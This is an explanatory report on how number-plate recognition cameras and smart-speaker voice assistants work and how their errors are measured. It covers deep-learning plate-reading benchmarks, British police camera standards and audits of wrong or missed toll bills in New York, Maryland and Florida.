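# Number-plate readers and voice assistants: privacy and reliability in everyday use

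## What plate readers and voice assistants do, and how their errors are measured

A plate reader is a camera with software that turns images of number plates into text. British police call the technology automatic number plate recognition (ANPR), and Americans mostly call it automated license plate reader (ALPR). Toll operators use it to bill drivers, car parks use it to open barriers, and police use it to look for stolen cars and wanted people. A voice assistant is a program that carries out spoken requests, such as Apple's Siri or Amazon's Alexa. People talk to it through a phone or a smart speaker, which is a loudspeaker with microphones and an internet connection.

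Both technologies now use deep learning. Engineers train a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, on labelled examples, which are pictures of plates with the correct text or recordings of speech with a transcript. Training gradually adjusts the numbers until the network's output mostly matches the labels. The remaining errors matter because these systems process enormous numbers of plates and sounds, and an output can have consequences for someone whether or not it is right.

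### One car past a camera

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents the agencies that issue plates in the United States and Canada, describes how plate readers work in its *License Plate Reader Program Best Practices Guide* (2025). The system first detects a vehicle. At a fixed site, a wire loop under the road or an infrared beam can trigger the camera. On a patrol car, the software searches the video for anything that looks like a plate, at up to 60 images a second, and can handle vehicles moving at up to 140 mph. Many cameras light the plate with infrared because the background reflects it and the characters do not. If a state prints a plate with the wrong inks, it may therefore look nearly blank to the camera even though people can read it easily.

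Next the software finds the plate in the picture. AAMVA counts this among the hardest steps because bumper stickers and other lettering can look like plates. The software then separates the characters from the background and identifies them one at a time. In one example in the guide, it cannot determine whether the first character is a B or an 8, or whether the third is a 6 or a G. Some systems also identify the issuing state from the plate's logo, graphics and typeface. That has become harder as plate designs have multiplied, from 1,965 in 2009 to 3,697 in 2024 across seven states that AAMVA sampled.

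The result, called a read, is the text of one plate with the time, the place and usually a photograph. How it is used depends on who runs the camera. On a cashless toll road, the operator charges the driver's account if the car carries a transponder (a small radio tag), and otherwise looks up the plate and bills the registered owner. Police systems compare the read with a list of wanted plates, called a hot list, and alert officers to a match. For fixed cameras in Britain, the Home Office's *National ANPR Standards for Policing and Law Enforcement* (2026) allow at most four seconds from read to alarm. The alert on an American patrol car's screen typically names the list and shows an infrared picture of the plate beside a colour picture of the car. AAMVA tells officers to validate the read before acting on it.

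The reading is then stored, whether or not the plate matched. The British police's national system keeps a record of every vehicle that passes one of its cameras, including those of no interest at the time, and deletes it after 12 months unless it is needed for an investigation, according to *National ANPR Service* (2025), the system's data protection assessment. The time before deletion, called the retention period, varies from place to place in the United States.

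### One request through a speaker

A smart speaker's microphones are already on before somebody says, "Alexa, turn off the kitchen light." A small neural network inside the device repeatedly scores the last second or so of sound for its resemblance to the wake word, the phrase that makes an assistant start recording a request. Until a score is high enough, the device overwrites the sound in its temporary memory and sends nothing on.

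Once the score passes the mark, the device starts to record and usually streams the audio to the company's servers, though some phones and newer speakers do more of the work themselves. A much larger network on the servers turns the sound into text, a step called speech recognition. Other software then identifies the request, finds "kitchen light" among the devices the household has registered, and sends the command to turn it off. The company may keep the recording, the transcript and a log of what the assistant did, for a period that depends on its policy and the customer's settings.

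Mishearing a request about a light is among the least serious errors a voice assistant can make. Alexa+, Amazon's generative AI version of Alexa, can also call an Uber or order food (Dataconomy, 2026), so a misheard request can now cost money.

In both chains, a sensor runs all the time and mostly captures people of no interest, such as drivers on their way to work or a family talking over dinner. A trained network turns the raw signal into text, the text triggers an action without anyone deciding on it in that instance, and a record remains. However, a speaker that works as intended discards the uninteresting material within seconds, but a police plate reader stores it. Investigators value these stored records because nobody knows in advance which car will matter. Drivers also have less choice, since anyone who takes a car onto the road has to display a plate. A household chooses to buy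 its speaker, though its guests do not.

### What deep learning replaced, and how far the two have spread

British police scientists invented plate readers in 1976, before the current wave of AI, and for decades engineers wrote the rules by hand. The software looked for a bright rectangle with strong vertical edges, cut it into pieces, compared each piece with stored letter shapes, and checked that the sequence fitted the national format. These rules work well on clean plates in one typeface but badly on plates with dirt, glare or unfamiliar designs. A neural network learns its equivalent of these rules from examples, as the next section explains.

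Speech recognition began a similar change around 2010. Earlier recognisers combined parts that specialists built separately: a statistical model of how each speech sound varies, a pronunciation dictionary, and a table of which words tend to follow which. Neural networks first replaced the model of sounds. Later, single networks that convert audio to text replaced most of the remaining parts, and they handle noise and untidy everyday speech far better.

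Nobody publishes a complete count of American plate readers. Flock Safety, the largest supplier, told the *Washington Post* in August 2026 that it ran more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities and recorded roughly 20 billion scans a month, according to Young Americans for Liberty, a group that campaigns against the cameras. That is around 670 million scans a day, or about two per US resident. SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026) reports that DeFlock, a volunteer-run site, had mapped 133,607 readers by the same month, about 110,000 of them Flock's, though the map is probably incomplete. In Britain, *National ANPR Service* puts the police network at 12,076 camera sets and 1,878 mobile cameras, with more than 100 million reads a day, or about one and a half per resident.

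Smart speaker ownership has to be estimated from surveys. Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2026* (2026) found that 39% of Americans aged 12 and over owned one in January 2026, an estimated 112 million people. The share rose from 7% in 2017 to 33% in 2021, then barely moved until this year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure, 35% of adults in February. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on the same Pew survey, found that about seven in ten of all adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Amazon says it has sold more than 600 million Alexa devices worldwide, but that total must include many that are no longer used. Speaker surveys, however, miss everyone who uses an assistant only on a phone, and Edison Research found that 91% of Americans over 12 own a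 smartphone.

### Five measures of error

*Read accuracy* is the share of plate reads that are entirely correct. One wrong character, or the wrong issuing state, makes the whole read a misread. Software that gets each character right 99% of the time, with errors independent of one another, will read all seven characters of a British plate correctly only about 93% of the time (0.99⁷). A claim of 99% accuracy means little unless the vendor specifies whether it refers to characters or plates.

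The error rate also depends on which plates are counted. The Home Office requires fixed cameras to capture 98% of the plates that a person could see from the camera's position, and to read 95% of the captured plates correctly. A camera that just meets both requirements therefore reads about 93 of every 100 visible plates correctly. For a camera in a moving police car, the capture requirement falls to 80%, which lowers the result to 76 of every 100. Actual performance may be much better than these minimums. But a national network that took in 100 million reads a day and only just met the 95% requirement would produce about five million misreads daily.

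Most of those misreads would have no effect, because the wrong text would match no list. Police and drivers have more reason to care about *alert precision*, the share of alerts that are correct. If a system sends 20 alerts in a week and 5 of them point to a car that is on the list, alert precision is 25%. Alert precision can be low even when read accuracy is high, because it also depends on the *base rate*, which is how common the thing sought is among everything scanned. If 2 of the 10,000 cars that pass a camera are wanted, the base rate is 0.02%. A few misreads that happen to match listed plates can then outnumber the genuine matches, as happened in Roseville, California.

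A *false activation* occurs when an assistant starts to record although nobody said the wake word. Testers usually count false activations per hour or per day, because there is no obvious number of opportunities for error to divide by. If a speaker sits beside a television for 24 hours and records three times, though the wake word is never said, the rate is three a day. Missed wake words can be given as a percentage of the times someone said the wake word, so a speaker that ignores 4 of 100 genuine wake words has a miss rate of 4%.

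For what comes after the wake word, researchers use the *word error rate*. They compare the transcript with what the person said and count the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I), then divide by the number of words actually spoken (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

If someone says "turn off the kitchen light" and the system transcribes it as "turn off the chicken light", it has substituted one word in five, a word error rate of 20%. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words also count as errors.

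The formula's main weakness is that it treats every word alike. "Turn off kitchen light" is missing a word and also scores 20%, but the assistant would do the right thing. "Turn *on* the kitchen light" scores 20% too and has the opposite effect. A recogniser can therefore improve its word error rate by getting more small words right while failing on names and commands as often as before. An average also doesn't show which speakers the errors affect.

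### Moving the threshold

A recogniser's output generally comes with a confidence score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system acts on an output only when its score is above that threshold. Otherwise, the system discards the output or passes it to a person.

Take a household that says the wake word 100 times a week. With invented but plausible figures, three settings of the same device might turn out like this:

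| Confidence threshold | Genuine requests missed, per week | False activations, per week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the speaker rarely fails to respond to its owner, but it records a dozen snippets of private conversation. At 0.9 it records none, but it misses enough requests to be irritating. No threshold minimizes both errors. Reducing both would require a better network or better microphones, and the company would still have to choose a threshold.

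Plate readers involve the same choice, except that a person can review the doubtful cases. If the software scores a plate's first character as 55% B and 45% 8, a police force that discards such reads will miss some stolen cars, and a force that acts on them will stop some innocent people. A toll operator can pay a clerk to check the picture. AAMVA notes that most applications require a manual check of the results "at some point", which could be after the bill has gone out.

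Which kind of error an operator tries harder to avoid will depend partly on who bears the consequences. Colorado's E-470 toll road lost 8% of its toll revenue to plates it could not bill because they were misread or illegible, according to a December 2023 figure that AAMVA cites. The operator bears that loss, but a bill sent to the wrong owner costs it very little unless the owner complains, and the owner does most of the work of correcting it. Similarly, smart-speaker companies hear about ignored requests from annoyed customers, while false activations mostly go unnoticed.

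### Three sources of harm

These measures all concern recognition, but a plate reader or voice assistant can harm people even when it recognises everything correctly. It helps to distinguish three sources of harm.

One kind of harm comes from recognition errors. A plate reader can misread a B as an 8 and match an innocent driver's plate to a stolen car's, or a voice assistant can mistake speech on television for its wake word. Better recognition networks reduce this kind of harm, and so does having an officer check the photograph before stopping the car.

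Another kind of error occurs when a system recognises its input correctly but relies on a wrong record. Suppose an owner reports a car stolen and the police recover it, but nobody takes the plate off the list. The next camera reads the plate correctly and sends an alert. An officer who compares the photograph with the text will find that they match, so only keeping the list up to date prevents the error. British rules require forces to review their lists at least every 28 days, and the system automatically deletes an entry 56 days after its last revision, according to *National ANPR Service*. This limits how long an error can last, but it can still cause harm for weeks. A voice assistant makes a similar but less serious error when it hears "call Anna" correctly and dials a number Anna gave up last year.

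The remaining source of complaints is correct recognition used in a way people object to. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) cites local reports that an internal investigation in Reynoldsburg, Ohio, found that a police officer had used plate-reader data more than 40 times to track a former domestic partner. That account involves no misreads, and wrong reads would have been useless to the officer. For voice assistants, the corresponding complaint is about who hears a recording after the request is over and what the company does with it.

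Public debate tends to treat these as one problem. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), from the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm that opposes the cameras, lists more than 100 incidents, including both romantic stalking and wrongful stops. The list shows that both happen, but not how often, because it doesn't count the searches and stops that were proper. A remedy for one problem can also worsen the other. More accurate recognition would have spared some of the drivers who were wrongly stopped, but it would also have made the Reynoldsburg officer's searches more reliable.

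## How a neural network reads a number plate, and how well

Researchers measure recognition errors with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of labelled pictures on which they can compare systems. Laroca, Estevam and colleagues (2025) report one of the broadest tests for number plates in *Advancing Multinational License Plate Recognition Through Synthetic and Real Data Fusion*. They trained 16 recognition networks and tested them on 12 public datasets, about 33,500 photographs in all, mostly from Brazil, China, Taiwan, Europe and the United States. Their best system runs three networks in a row. The first finds the plate, the second locates its corners so that software can straighten it, and the third outputs the characters.

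### Finding and straightening the plate

The detector belongs to the YOLO ("you only look once") family. It processes the whole photograph in one pass and outputs boxes, each with a confidence score. Laroca and colleagues count a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than 70% of the total area the two cover. By that measure, the detector found 99.5% of the plates. About 2.6% of its boxes were false alarms, though some of these contained real, unlabelled plates in the background. Finding the plate is close to solved on reasonably clear photographs, although AAMVA counts it among the hardest steps.

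A plate photographed from the side appears as a skewed four-sided shape. The corner-finding network marks its four corners, missing them by about 1.5% of the plate's diagonal on average. Software then calculates the perspective transformation that would move those corners to the corners of an upright rectangle, and applies it to the picture. Averaged over the 16 recognisers, this straightening raised the share of plates read correctly from 94.9% to 96.4%, which removes more than a quarter of the errors.

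### Reading without cutting out the letters

Older software split the plate into single characters before identifying them, so a bolt head or two touching letters could cause errors in the rest of the reading. The best recogniser in the benchmark, TRBA, reads the plate without splitting it. It is a 2019 design for reading any text in photographs, such as shop signs.

TRBA first turns the straightened picture into a row of about two dozen columns. Each column is a list of numbers describing the strokes and gaps in one vertical slice of the plate. A letter usually spans several slices, so another layer passes information along the row in both directions to give each column context from its neighbours.

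A part called the decoder then produces the text one character at a time. Before each character, it compares its internal state, which summarises the output so far, with every column *hᵢ* and gives that column a score *eᵢ*. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the columns:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

Engineers call this mechanism attention. On a plate that reads ABC1234, nearly all the weight at the first step falls on the columns that cover the A. The decoder classifies the average *c* as an A and updates its state, and at the next step the weight moves to the B. The decoder stops when it outputs a special end symbol, so the same network can handle plates of different lengths. The training examples consist only of pictures and their text, so nobody has to mark where each letter is. During training, the weights come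 to fall on the right columns because that produces the correct text.

Since the decoder's state includes the earlier characters, the network also learns which sequences are common, such as the three letters followed by four digits on older Brazilian plates. This helps it read a smudged character on a familiar kind of plate, but can cause errors on an unfamiliar one.

### Artificial plates

Laroca and colleagues had only about 15,000 real training images for six plate layouts, so they made 700,000 artificial ones. They created 100,000 by placing random characters on blank templates and adding shadows, noise and tilt. They made another 300,000 by swapping characters within photographs of real plates, which keeps the lighting consistent. The remaining 300,000 came from a generative network that turned a colour-coded map (red where a 0 should go, dark brown for an A) into a realistic plate.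 Many of its plates had defects, such as a character halfway between a 0 and an 8, so the researchers ran an existing recogniser on millions of them and kept those with the highest confidence scores.

Adding the artificial plates to the training data raised the 16 recognisers' average accuracy from 88.1% to 96.4%. Photographs were still necessary, since training on templates alone gave 46.5%, but far fewer were needed with the artificial plates. When trained on only a tenth of the real images, the recogniser TRBA read 0.9% of the test plates correctly, and adding artificial plates raised this to 94.5%. A developer can thus prepare for a new plate design with fairly few photographs, before many cars carry it.

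### Familiar and unfamiliar data

The researchers used eight of the datasets for both training and testing, with different photographs for each. TRBA averaged 97.9% on these. The other four datasets played no part in training, which is closer to what happens when a customer installs a camera in a new place. There the average fell to 92.9%:

| Dataset not used in training | Plates | TRBA | Average of 16 recognisers |
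|---|---|---|---|
| OpenALPR-EU (Europe) | 108 | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| PKU (China) | 2,253 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| CLPD (China) | 1,200 | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| CD-HARD (various countries) | 104 | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Average of the four | | 92.9% | 87.7% |

The drop is real but easy to misinterpret, because CD-HARD supplies under 3% of the plates but makes up a quarter of the average. If all 3,665 plates count equally, TRBA read about 97.7% of them, slightly more than the 97.1% it read on the familiar datasets when pooled the same way. New cameras by themselves therefore did little to reduce accuracy. The recognisers failed on CD-HARD mainly because it contains plate designs absent from the training data, such as those of Dubai and New South Wales, often at steep angles. Several of the errors on CLPD also involved a missing design, the green eight-character plate of Chinese electric cars.

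Accuracy fell more for some kinds of network than for others. For a network with a separate output for each character position, it fell from 97.1% on the familiar datasets to 85.9% on the new ones. Laroca and colleagues think this network had learned the character patterns of the training plates too well. For Fast-OCR, which detects each character as a separate object, accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 90.2%.

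Commercial products had the same weakness. On photographs from Brazilian toll plazas, the 2023 version of OpenALPR read 90.7% of the old Brazilian plates but 47.8% of those in the newer design used by Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. It read 95.6% of car plates and 43.0% of motorcycle plates, which are smaller and have two rows of characters. TRBA read 97.3% of all the plates, but it had trained on other photographs from the same toll plazas. The comparison is fairer on the PKU dataset, where TRBA also had no training images. There, TRBA read 99.4% of plates and OpenALPR read 96.0%.

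The benchmark is also more lenient than the standard a police camera must meet. It scores only the characters, not the issuing state, and treats all Chinese characters, including the one that identifies the province, as a single symbol. Some reads it scores as correct might therefore be misreads under the definition that matters for an American hot list.

### From characters to plates

*An Embedded Real-Time License Plate Recognition System for Complex Traffic Scenes* (Pasqual, Lokugeegana and colleagues, 2026) describes a reader built for Sri Lankan roads that runs on a small, low-power board. The reader identified 97.42% of characters correctly but only 87.88% of plates.

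If errors on different characters were independent, a seven-character plate would be read correctly 0.9742⁷ of the time, or about 83%. Seven is an assumption, because Pasqual and colleagues do not give a plate length and they pad shorter formats with spaces. For six characters, the figure would be about 85%. The measured accuracy for whole plates is higher than both, but the test set had only 165 plates, so chance could explain much of the gap.

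Better evidence comes from Brazil, where plates have seven characters in both the old and new designs. Wojcik, Lima and colleagues (*LPLC*, 2025) sorted plates from traffic cameras by how legible they were to a person, then ran a recogniser called PARSeq-tiny on about 11,000 of them. The third column below shows the results expected if errors were independent.

| Legibility | Characters correct | Plates correct if errors were independent | Plates actually correct |
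|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 99.52% | 96.7% | 98.07% |
| Good | 98.40% | 89.3% | 92.32% |
| Poor | 93.78% | 63.8% | 72.34% |
| All | 98.08% | 87.3% | 91.37% |

The actual share of plates read correctly is higher in every row because errors cluster on the same plates. For example, software might get 14 characters wrong on 100 seven-character plates. It would misread 14 plates if each error fell on a different one, but only two if the errors were all on two muddy plates. Character accuracy is 98% in both cases. A second recogniser, trained on toll-plaza photographs, shows a stronger effect. It read 86.30% of characters correctly, which would mean 36% of plates if errors were independent, but it read 66.84% of plates correctly.

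When misreads cluster on certain plates, most drivers get fewer than the average. But someone with a bent or worn plate drives past the cameras with it every day, and may get far more.

### Look-alike characters, dirt, angle and speed

In the examples that Laroca and colleagues examined, the remaining errors of the two best recognisers were confusions between characters that look alike, often on blurry or marked plates. The plate format can sometimes resolve these. An O and a 0 can look almost identical, but the third and fourth characters on a current British plate are always digits, so the software can rule out an O there. In Brazil the fifth character is a digit on old plates and a letter on Mercosur ones, so the software must identify the design before it can apply the rule. American states issue thousands of designs and sell personalised plates, so format rules are less useful for them.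 No format rule can separate a 2 from a 7, since both are digits, and if dirt hides the bottom stroke of the 2, the software may not be able to tell them apart from the image either.

Auza Banegas, Calvimontes Vera and colleagues (2026), in *BLPR*, took 3,541 photographs in La Paz, Bolivia, and recorded what was wrong with the plates. They counted 3,241 skewed plates, 1,067 blurred, 760 in poor light, 584 damaged and 543 partly hidden. Some plates had several of these problems. Skew is the most common problem but also the easiest to fix, because all the characters are still there, whereas blur and dirt remove information.

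Camera settings solve most of the problem of reading plates on fast-moving cars. Pasqual and colleagues used an exposure of 1/1200 of a second, during which a car at 250 km/h moves about 6 cm, and took ten frames a second, so that the plate should appear in two pictures even at that speed. Their detector, first trained on a Chinese dataset made up mostly of cars, missed the plates on motorbikes and buses until they trained it further on Sri Lankan traffic.

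### Illegible plates and invented characters

Most benchmark photographs are clearer than those from roadside cameras. To correct for this, Wojcik, Machoski and colleagues extended the Brazilian collection in *LPLCv2* (2026) to 41,487 plates from more than 700 traffic cameras, including some faulty ones. They rated 44% of the plates perfect, 25% good, 18% poor and 13% illegible, though this mix may not match ordinary traffic.

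One response is to set unusable plates aside before trying to read them. Researchers trained a network to separate usable plates from the rest, and it scored about 97% on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Sorting plates into all four classes is harder, partly because the same person may label the same plate differently on different occasions. When the researchers corrected the labels in the original collection without changing the network, the score on this task rose from 74.5% to 84.4%.

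Another approach is to sharpen the picture with a super-resolution network, which turns a small, blurred image into a large, crisp one. In the 2025 study, Wojcik and colleagues applied three of these networks to 11,027 plates before recognition. The best one improved the reading of 647 plates and worsened 1,945. It worsened 1,069 of the about 1,800 poor plates, which needed the most help. The other two networks worsened the reading of around nine plates in ten.

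One of these networks also produced characters that were not on the plate. Training rewards such networks for output that resembles a sharp plate, so where blur has destroyed a character, they fill the space with a plausible one. This mistake could be harder to catch than an ordinary misread, because the text would match the enhanced picture. An officer would have to compare the text with the original photograph to check it.

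Super-resolution can do better when developers train it for the specific camera. In *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition*, Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues (2026) gave 99 teams five consecutive low-resolution pictures of each of 3,000 Brazilian plates. The teams could also train on pictures from the same camera. Earlier methods had struggled to exceed 50–60% on real low-quality images. The winners reached 82.13% by training a super-resolution network and a recogniser together, but the third-placed team reached 80.17% without super-resolution. The strongest entries all combined evidence from the five pictures, since a character that is unclear in one may be clear in another.

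The competition also measured whether systems' confidence scores were useful. The third-placed system's scores were on average only 2.4 percentage points higher for correct reads than for incorrect ones. The gap was 22.8 points for the system in 17th place, which read 77.30% of the plates correctly. An operator who wants to send doubtful reads to a clerk might reasonably prefer the less accurate system, because no confidence threshold can separate correct reads from incorrect ones if both get nearly the same score. Wojcik and colleagues likewise found that recognisers often give incorrect reads high confidence scores, especially when most of the plate is legible but one or two characters are not.

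### Vision-language models as a fallback

A vision-language model is a general AI model that accepts pictures as well as text, so a developer can ask it to read a plate. Tijjani, Mustapaha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models as a Zero-Shot Learning Alternative*, tested five of them on 88 difficult photographs from Nigeria. The best, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, read 37 perfectly, and all five failed on one dirty, worn plate. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may well do better, but they still won't be able to read characters that have worn off.

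General models are also slow, so Auza Banegas and colleagues use one only as a fallback. Their system sends the picture to Gemma 3, a small model from Google, if the ordinary recogniser finds fewer than six characters or if its lowest confidence score for a character is below 15% of its highest. This happened for about 29% of plates. The fallback raised the average similarity between the output and the true text from 0.726 to 0.896, where 1 is an exact match. However, the average time per plate rose from 34 to 402 milliseconds, and the share of output characters that were correct fell from 92.7% to 91.0%. The fallback therefore supplied many characters that the recogniser had missed, along with some wrong ones.

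Much depends on how the developer sets the model to handle an unclear plate. *Video-based Vehicle Surveillance in the Wild* (2025) describes a system that instructs its model to predict at least six characters, so the model has to guess the rest if only four are visible. Pasqual and colleagues' recogniser instead replaces any character below a confidence threshold with a space. An incomplete plate is less useful for finding a car, but it cannot exactly match an innocent driver's complete one.

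### What official standards demand

British police cameras of every type must correctly read 95% of the plates they capture, but the share they must capture varies by type. The *National ANPR Standards for Policing and Law Enforcement* also require multi-lane cameras to capture 90% of plates on vehicles driving away, and CCTV cameras that double as plate readers to capture 85%. Cameras that only just meet both requirements would correctly read about 86 and 81 of every 100 eligible plates, respectively.

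For most types of camera, a plate is "eligible" only if it meets the British standard for reflectivity and a person could see it from the camera's position in the prevailing weather. Even with these exclusions, 95% is not easy to reach. PARSeq-tiny got 91.37% of the Brazilian plates right, although a person had been able to read all of them.

If a camera doesn't meet the standard, the police must fix it within 30 days or cut off its data. The *ANPR Compliance and Audit Standards* (2020) require forces to report each year how many cameras they run and how many they tested. The Home Office's testing guidance, *ANPR Evaluation*, links the performance figures to the legal duty to keep accurate data. According to the *National ANPR Service compliance dashboard*, forces regularly maintained 95% of cameras to the national standard in the first half of 2025. That figure measures maintenance, not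 the read rate. The standards don't cover cameras used only to enforce speed limits, or private systems that send no data to the police, such as those in many car parks.

The United States appears to have no binding national equivalent. According to a Justice Department document published by the ACLU, a civil liberties group, a committee once set out what police forces needed from plate readers as a first step towards a standard. Unless a police force writes its own test into the contract, it relies on the vendor's accuracy figure, such as Flock's claim of 93%, and on the vendor's choice of which plates to count.

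## Toll roads: wrong bills and unreadable plates in New York

The New York State Thruway has been cashless, with no toll booths, since November 2020. Cameras and sensors on overhead frames called gantries identify vehicles as they pass at full speed, so that the operator can determine who owes the toll. When the identification fails, the operator either loses the toll or bills someone who does not owe it.

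### From gantry to bill

The toll system first checks for a transponder, which in New York and many nearby states is an E-ZPass tag. *Data Analysis of Electronic Tolling and Customer Service Processes* (2023), from the Maryland Office of Legislative Audits, describes the whole process. Cameras photograph the front and rear plates of every vehicle, including those with a working tag. If the sensors detect no tag, because the driver has none, left it at home or has one that the equipment missed, software reads the plate and gives the result a confidence percentage. Staff check the low-confidence images by eye. The operator then looks for an account with that plate, or identifies the registered owner and sends a bill at a higher rate to cover the extra processing. In the 2022 fiscal year, 20.2 million of Maryland's 152.2 million toll transactions, or 13%, led to a bill based on the plate.

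The operator has to decide how confident the software must be in a plate reading before a bill goes out without a clerk checking the image. In an invented example, 100,000 cars without tags pass in a week. With a strict threshold, clerks check 10,000 images and 90 wrong bills go out, while with a looser one they check 2,000 images and 400 wrong bills go out. If each check takes ten seconds, the operator saves about 22 hours of work by choosing the looser threshold, but bills 310 more people for trips they did not make.

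The number of wrong bills is hard to estimate from published accuracy figures. BGR's *How Often Are Toll Cameras Wrong?* cites a study for Washington State's Transportation Commission that put the accuracy of plate readers above 95% as of 2024, and infers that toll cameras are wrong up to 5% of the time. Even if that is the misread rate, the rate of wrong bills is lower, because clerks catch some misreads and others match no registered plate. Inex Technologies, which makes the software, claims a false-positive rate below 0.05%. If that were the share of cars billed to the wrong owner, a rate of 0.05% would still produce about 10,000 wrong bills a year on Maryland's toll volume. BGR also reports that 194,000 toll tickets in Florida were reversed in 2015 and 2016 because of misread plates, though the technology has improved since.

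### Three weeks of Thruway tolls

The office of New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the Thruway Authority's billing in September 2025. The auditors examined about 22.4 million transactions from three weeks in April and May 2022, according to *Cashless tolling has real flaws* (2026) on the local news site FingerLakes1.com. They concluded that the Authority generally charged tolls accurately. The Authority could not bill about 91,700 of the transactions, or 0.4%, for reasons that included unreadable plates.

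That percentage understates how often plate reading failed, because most of the 22.4 million trips involved a tag. According to a Thruway spokesman quoted by the Post-Journal (2023), E-ZPass accounted for 86% of transactions after November 2020. If the same share applied in those three weeks, about 3.1 million trips depended on reading the plate, and the Authority failed to bill roughly 3% of them.

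Some plates that count as unreadable are legible to a person. An earlier audit by the Comptroller's office, from May 2023, found that the Authority had lost revenue because its automated process rejected images of identifiable plates, radio station WRFA reported. The auditors recommended that the Authority bill for every rejected image in which staff could identify the plate by eye, according to the Post-Journal. An operator can therefore reduce its losses without better software by having staff check more rejected images.

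An unbilled trip costs the Authority money but doesn't harm the driver. The audit's other main finding was that some drivers paid too much.

### What went wrong at interchange 25A

Auditors examined about 889,000 transactions at Interchange 25A, near Schenectady. They found about 36,000 tolls that the Authority appeared to have charged wrongly and 8,000 that it should have charged but did not, an error rate of about 5%. FingerLakes1.com's first report, *Audit finds flaws in NY Thruway toll billing, discounts, and customer service* (2025), applied the 5% to all 22 million transactions, which would have meant about 1.1 million errors instead of 44,000. The site's 2026 article correctly gives the figure as the rate for one interchange in one period.

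Nothing reported from the audit shows that plate reading caused these errors, and their pattern suggests that it was not the main cause. Short trips through 25A are meant to be free under an agreement with the state's Department of Transportation, according to the 2025 article, but the system did not always apply that exemption correctly. A misread usually charges the wrong owner, whereas many of these drivers seem to have been charged for their own trips, which should have been free. There is also little reason for misreads to concentrate at an interchange with an unusual toll rule.

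Failed identification may still have contributed. The software presumably identifies a short trip by matching records of the same vehicle at two places, which it can't do if the equipment misses the tag or plate at one of them. State Senator Joseph Griffo took up a similar case in *Thruway Authority must ensure cashless tolling system working as intended* (2022). The Authority had charged a driver more than $6 for a trip of about 15 miles that should have cost 67 cents, because the equipment had not read her transponder properly. The auditors recommended that the Authority review its charges at 25A and look for the causes of incorrect tolls, which suggests that the audit had not fully explained the errors.

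In its reply, the Authority agreed that it charged tolls accurately "with a limited number of exceptions", as the business journal CNYBJ reported. It said it already reviewed transactions routinely but accepted that it should improve its quality checks. It agreed to carry out most of the nine recommendations.

Complaints have continued, and in December 2026 Griffo asked the Authority to bring back some staffed booths beside the cashless lanes, according to FingerLakes1.com's *Griffo wants staffed toll lanes back* (2026). The Authority refused, saying that cars braking for a booth next to traffic at highway speed would be dangerous. The site estimates that staff alone would cost about $10 million a year for 20 lanes open around the clock, or $52.5 million for 104 lanes. Reviewing more images and correcting the charges at 25A would probably cost much less and would address the faults the auditors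 found.

### Bills for somebody else's trip

Maryland's auditors did find tolls charged to the wrong people. They searched records from April 2021 to February 2022 and identified 82,847 customers whom the state's toll agency might have charged more than once for the same trip. They examined 65 of these customers closely and found that the agency had wrongly charged 62. Of those, 36 had paid at least twice for one trip, and 26 had paid for an unrelated vehicle's trip. In one case, cameras in two neighbouring lanes had each recorded the same car.

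The auditors chose the 65 by judgement from a group already under suspicion, so the result can't be used to estimate how many Maryland drivers received wrong bills. But it contradicts the agency's explanation that customers caused many of the apparent errors, for example by mounting their tags badly. The agency's own report described charges to the wrong customer as rare, but it relied on a single week in September 2022, after the period the auditors studied.

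New plate designs also cause trouble. BGR mentions reports that toll cameras were having trouble reading Pennsylvania's new plates as recently as February 2026, but it gives no error count, so the scale of the problem is unclear. The complaint is plausible because recognisers do badly on unfamiliar designs.

Software can also read a plate correctly and still bill the wrong account, an error that better character recognition would not prevent. A trucking firm told the Buffalo television station WGRZ that the Thruway's equipment had recorded the plates of its leased trailers instead of the E-ZPass tags in the tractors pulling them, so the firm lost its usual corporate rate.

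A Florida case also seems to have involved a correct read. In WKMG ClickOrlando's *Lake County couple stuck with $500 toll bill* (2026), a couple who drive a red Volkswagen SUV say they were billed more than $500 in tolls, with photographs of what looked like a gold Toyota Camry. The bills carried the number of the temporary tag, a short-term plate for newly bought vehicles, that had come with their Volkswagen. The report does not establish how this happened. Someone may have copied or reused the tag, or the state's records may have linked one number to two cars.

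In either case, a clerk who checked only the characters would have approved the bill, but comparing the car in the photograph with the registered make and colour would have exposed the mistake immediately. The couple said one toll agency cancelled the charges on its roads, but that they could not reach anyone at the Florida Department of Transportation, which runs other toll roads. They waited an hour on one call before the line went dead.

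### Copied and obscured plates

When someone drives with a copy of another car's plate, the software reads the number correctly and the bill goes to the real plate's registered owner. The bills continue until the owner persuades the operator that two cars are using the same number. If the cars are of different makes, the photograph is enough to prove this. If they are the same model and colour, the owner may have to prove that their own car was somewhere else, perhaps with a receipt or a parking record. BGR suggests keeping such a record with an app that tracks one's driving.

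When a plate is obscured or altered, the operator usually loses the toll because it cannot identify anyone to bill. Sometimes, however, the visible characters resemble another driver's plate, and if the software guesses the missing ones, that driver can get the bill.

India met the problem as it began to replace toll barriers with gantries in 2026. Its new system combines plate readers with FASTag, the country's windscreen toll tag. In May the national highways authority warned that drivers were using tampered plates to avoid tolls, according to the OECD's *AI Toll System Faces Challenges from Tampered Plates* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Indian news reports. The government was also planning special tags for toll-exempt vehicles so that the system would not charge them by mistake, since a gantry has no attendant to wave them through.

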